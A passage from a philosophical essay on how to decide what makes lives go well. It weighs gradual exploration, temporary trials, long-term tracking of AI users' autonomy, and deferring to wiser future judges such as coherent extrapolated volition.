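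Gradual exploration would correct many mistakes. If people dread an enhanced memory because they expect never to get over a humiliation, a few volunteers could try it for a year and tell us what happened. Exploration would also give us insiders to ask about kinds of lives that nobody has led so far.

The most serious objection is that a change can produce the approval we would use to judge it, as Marta's implant did. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this could happen to whole societies. People might engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what they could have had. Everyone would then report that all was well, and nobody would see a reason to go further or turn back.

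We could partly meet this objection by making each change temporary. A mood device could switch off after a month, so that the person is back in her original state of mind when she decides whether to continue. Even then, she may remember the bliss only faintly, or crave it without having enjoyed it much. Some lives also can't be tried out this way. A month of bliss can't show what the ten-thousandth year would be like, and a greatly enhanced mind may be unable to keep its understanding after returning to an ordinary brain.

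Another safeguard is to measure more than contentment. Laukkonen and colleagues propose following users of AI systems over long periods and tracking their autonomy, skills and resilience as well as their mood. Such tracking could reveal that a cheerful user had become dependent on the system. But a hedonist will ask why a loss of autonomy should count as a warning if the user is happier and will remain so. Anyone who stops an experiment because happy users are losing autonomy is relying on a theory that values autonomy for itself, or on a guess that the happiness won't last.

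Small steps can also add up to a large mistake. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of removing something valuable without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one loss after fifty steps is about 64 per cent. But an optimizer that accepts only improvements may miss much better lives if the way to them leads through worse ones. The first person with a greatly enhanced mind might be miserably lonely, though a thousand such people could have wonderful friendships. Gradual exploration is still the best of these responses for lives fairly close to our own, where people can compare before and after. It becomes less useful as the changes affect the abilities people need to make that comparison.

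### Leaving the decision to wiser judges

Perhaps we don't need to choose a theory at all, because later generations may understand well-being much better than we do. An early proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. As Laukkonen and colleagues explain it, a superintelligent AI system would try to work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate. It would then act on those wishes instead of our present ones.

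Future judges might answer our question, for instance by showing that hedonism is false, or they might discover that we were asking the wrong question. A chemist in 1750 might have expected his successors to know exactly how much phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, a lump of charcoal contains. His successors know far more about burning, and they no longer use the concept. Wiser people may likewise stop asking how good a life is for the person who lives it, and ask several better questions instead. So we shouldn't give an optimizer our present list of theories and tell it to wait until someone finds out which one is true.

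Deferring to others is reasonable when we can recognise their expertise. We trust astronomers partly because they predict eclipses to the second, but we have no such test for wisdom about well-being. Suppose one group of our descendants lives in constant bliss and says that nothing else matters, and another lives much as we do and says that bliss without friendship is empty. The first group knows more about bliss, but may have lost the ability to care about anything else. The second may be too attached to its own way of life. To choose between them, we would need to know which changes improve people's judgement about well-being, which is very close to the question we hoped they would answer for us.

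Sufficiently informed people who have led different lives may still disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. Sobel's objection to ideal advisers also applies here, since a judge who has lived one kind of life may be unable to appreciate another. If the judges kept disagreeing, an optimizer would again have to decide how much weight to give each of them and face the problem of scaling.

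Deference can't be entirely neutral in the meantime, either. To leave future judges a real choice, an optimizer would have to avoid irreversible changes, such as replacing all human beings with blissful ones. If hedonism is true, every century of waiting means losing an enormous amount of bliss. But acting too early could lose even more, because if the optimizer is wrong about bliss, there may be nobody left who would want to correct the mistake. Waiting protects people's choices only if someone uses the time to think. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to set humanity's values permanently might do so without much reflection, and that later generations would inherit its mistakes.
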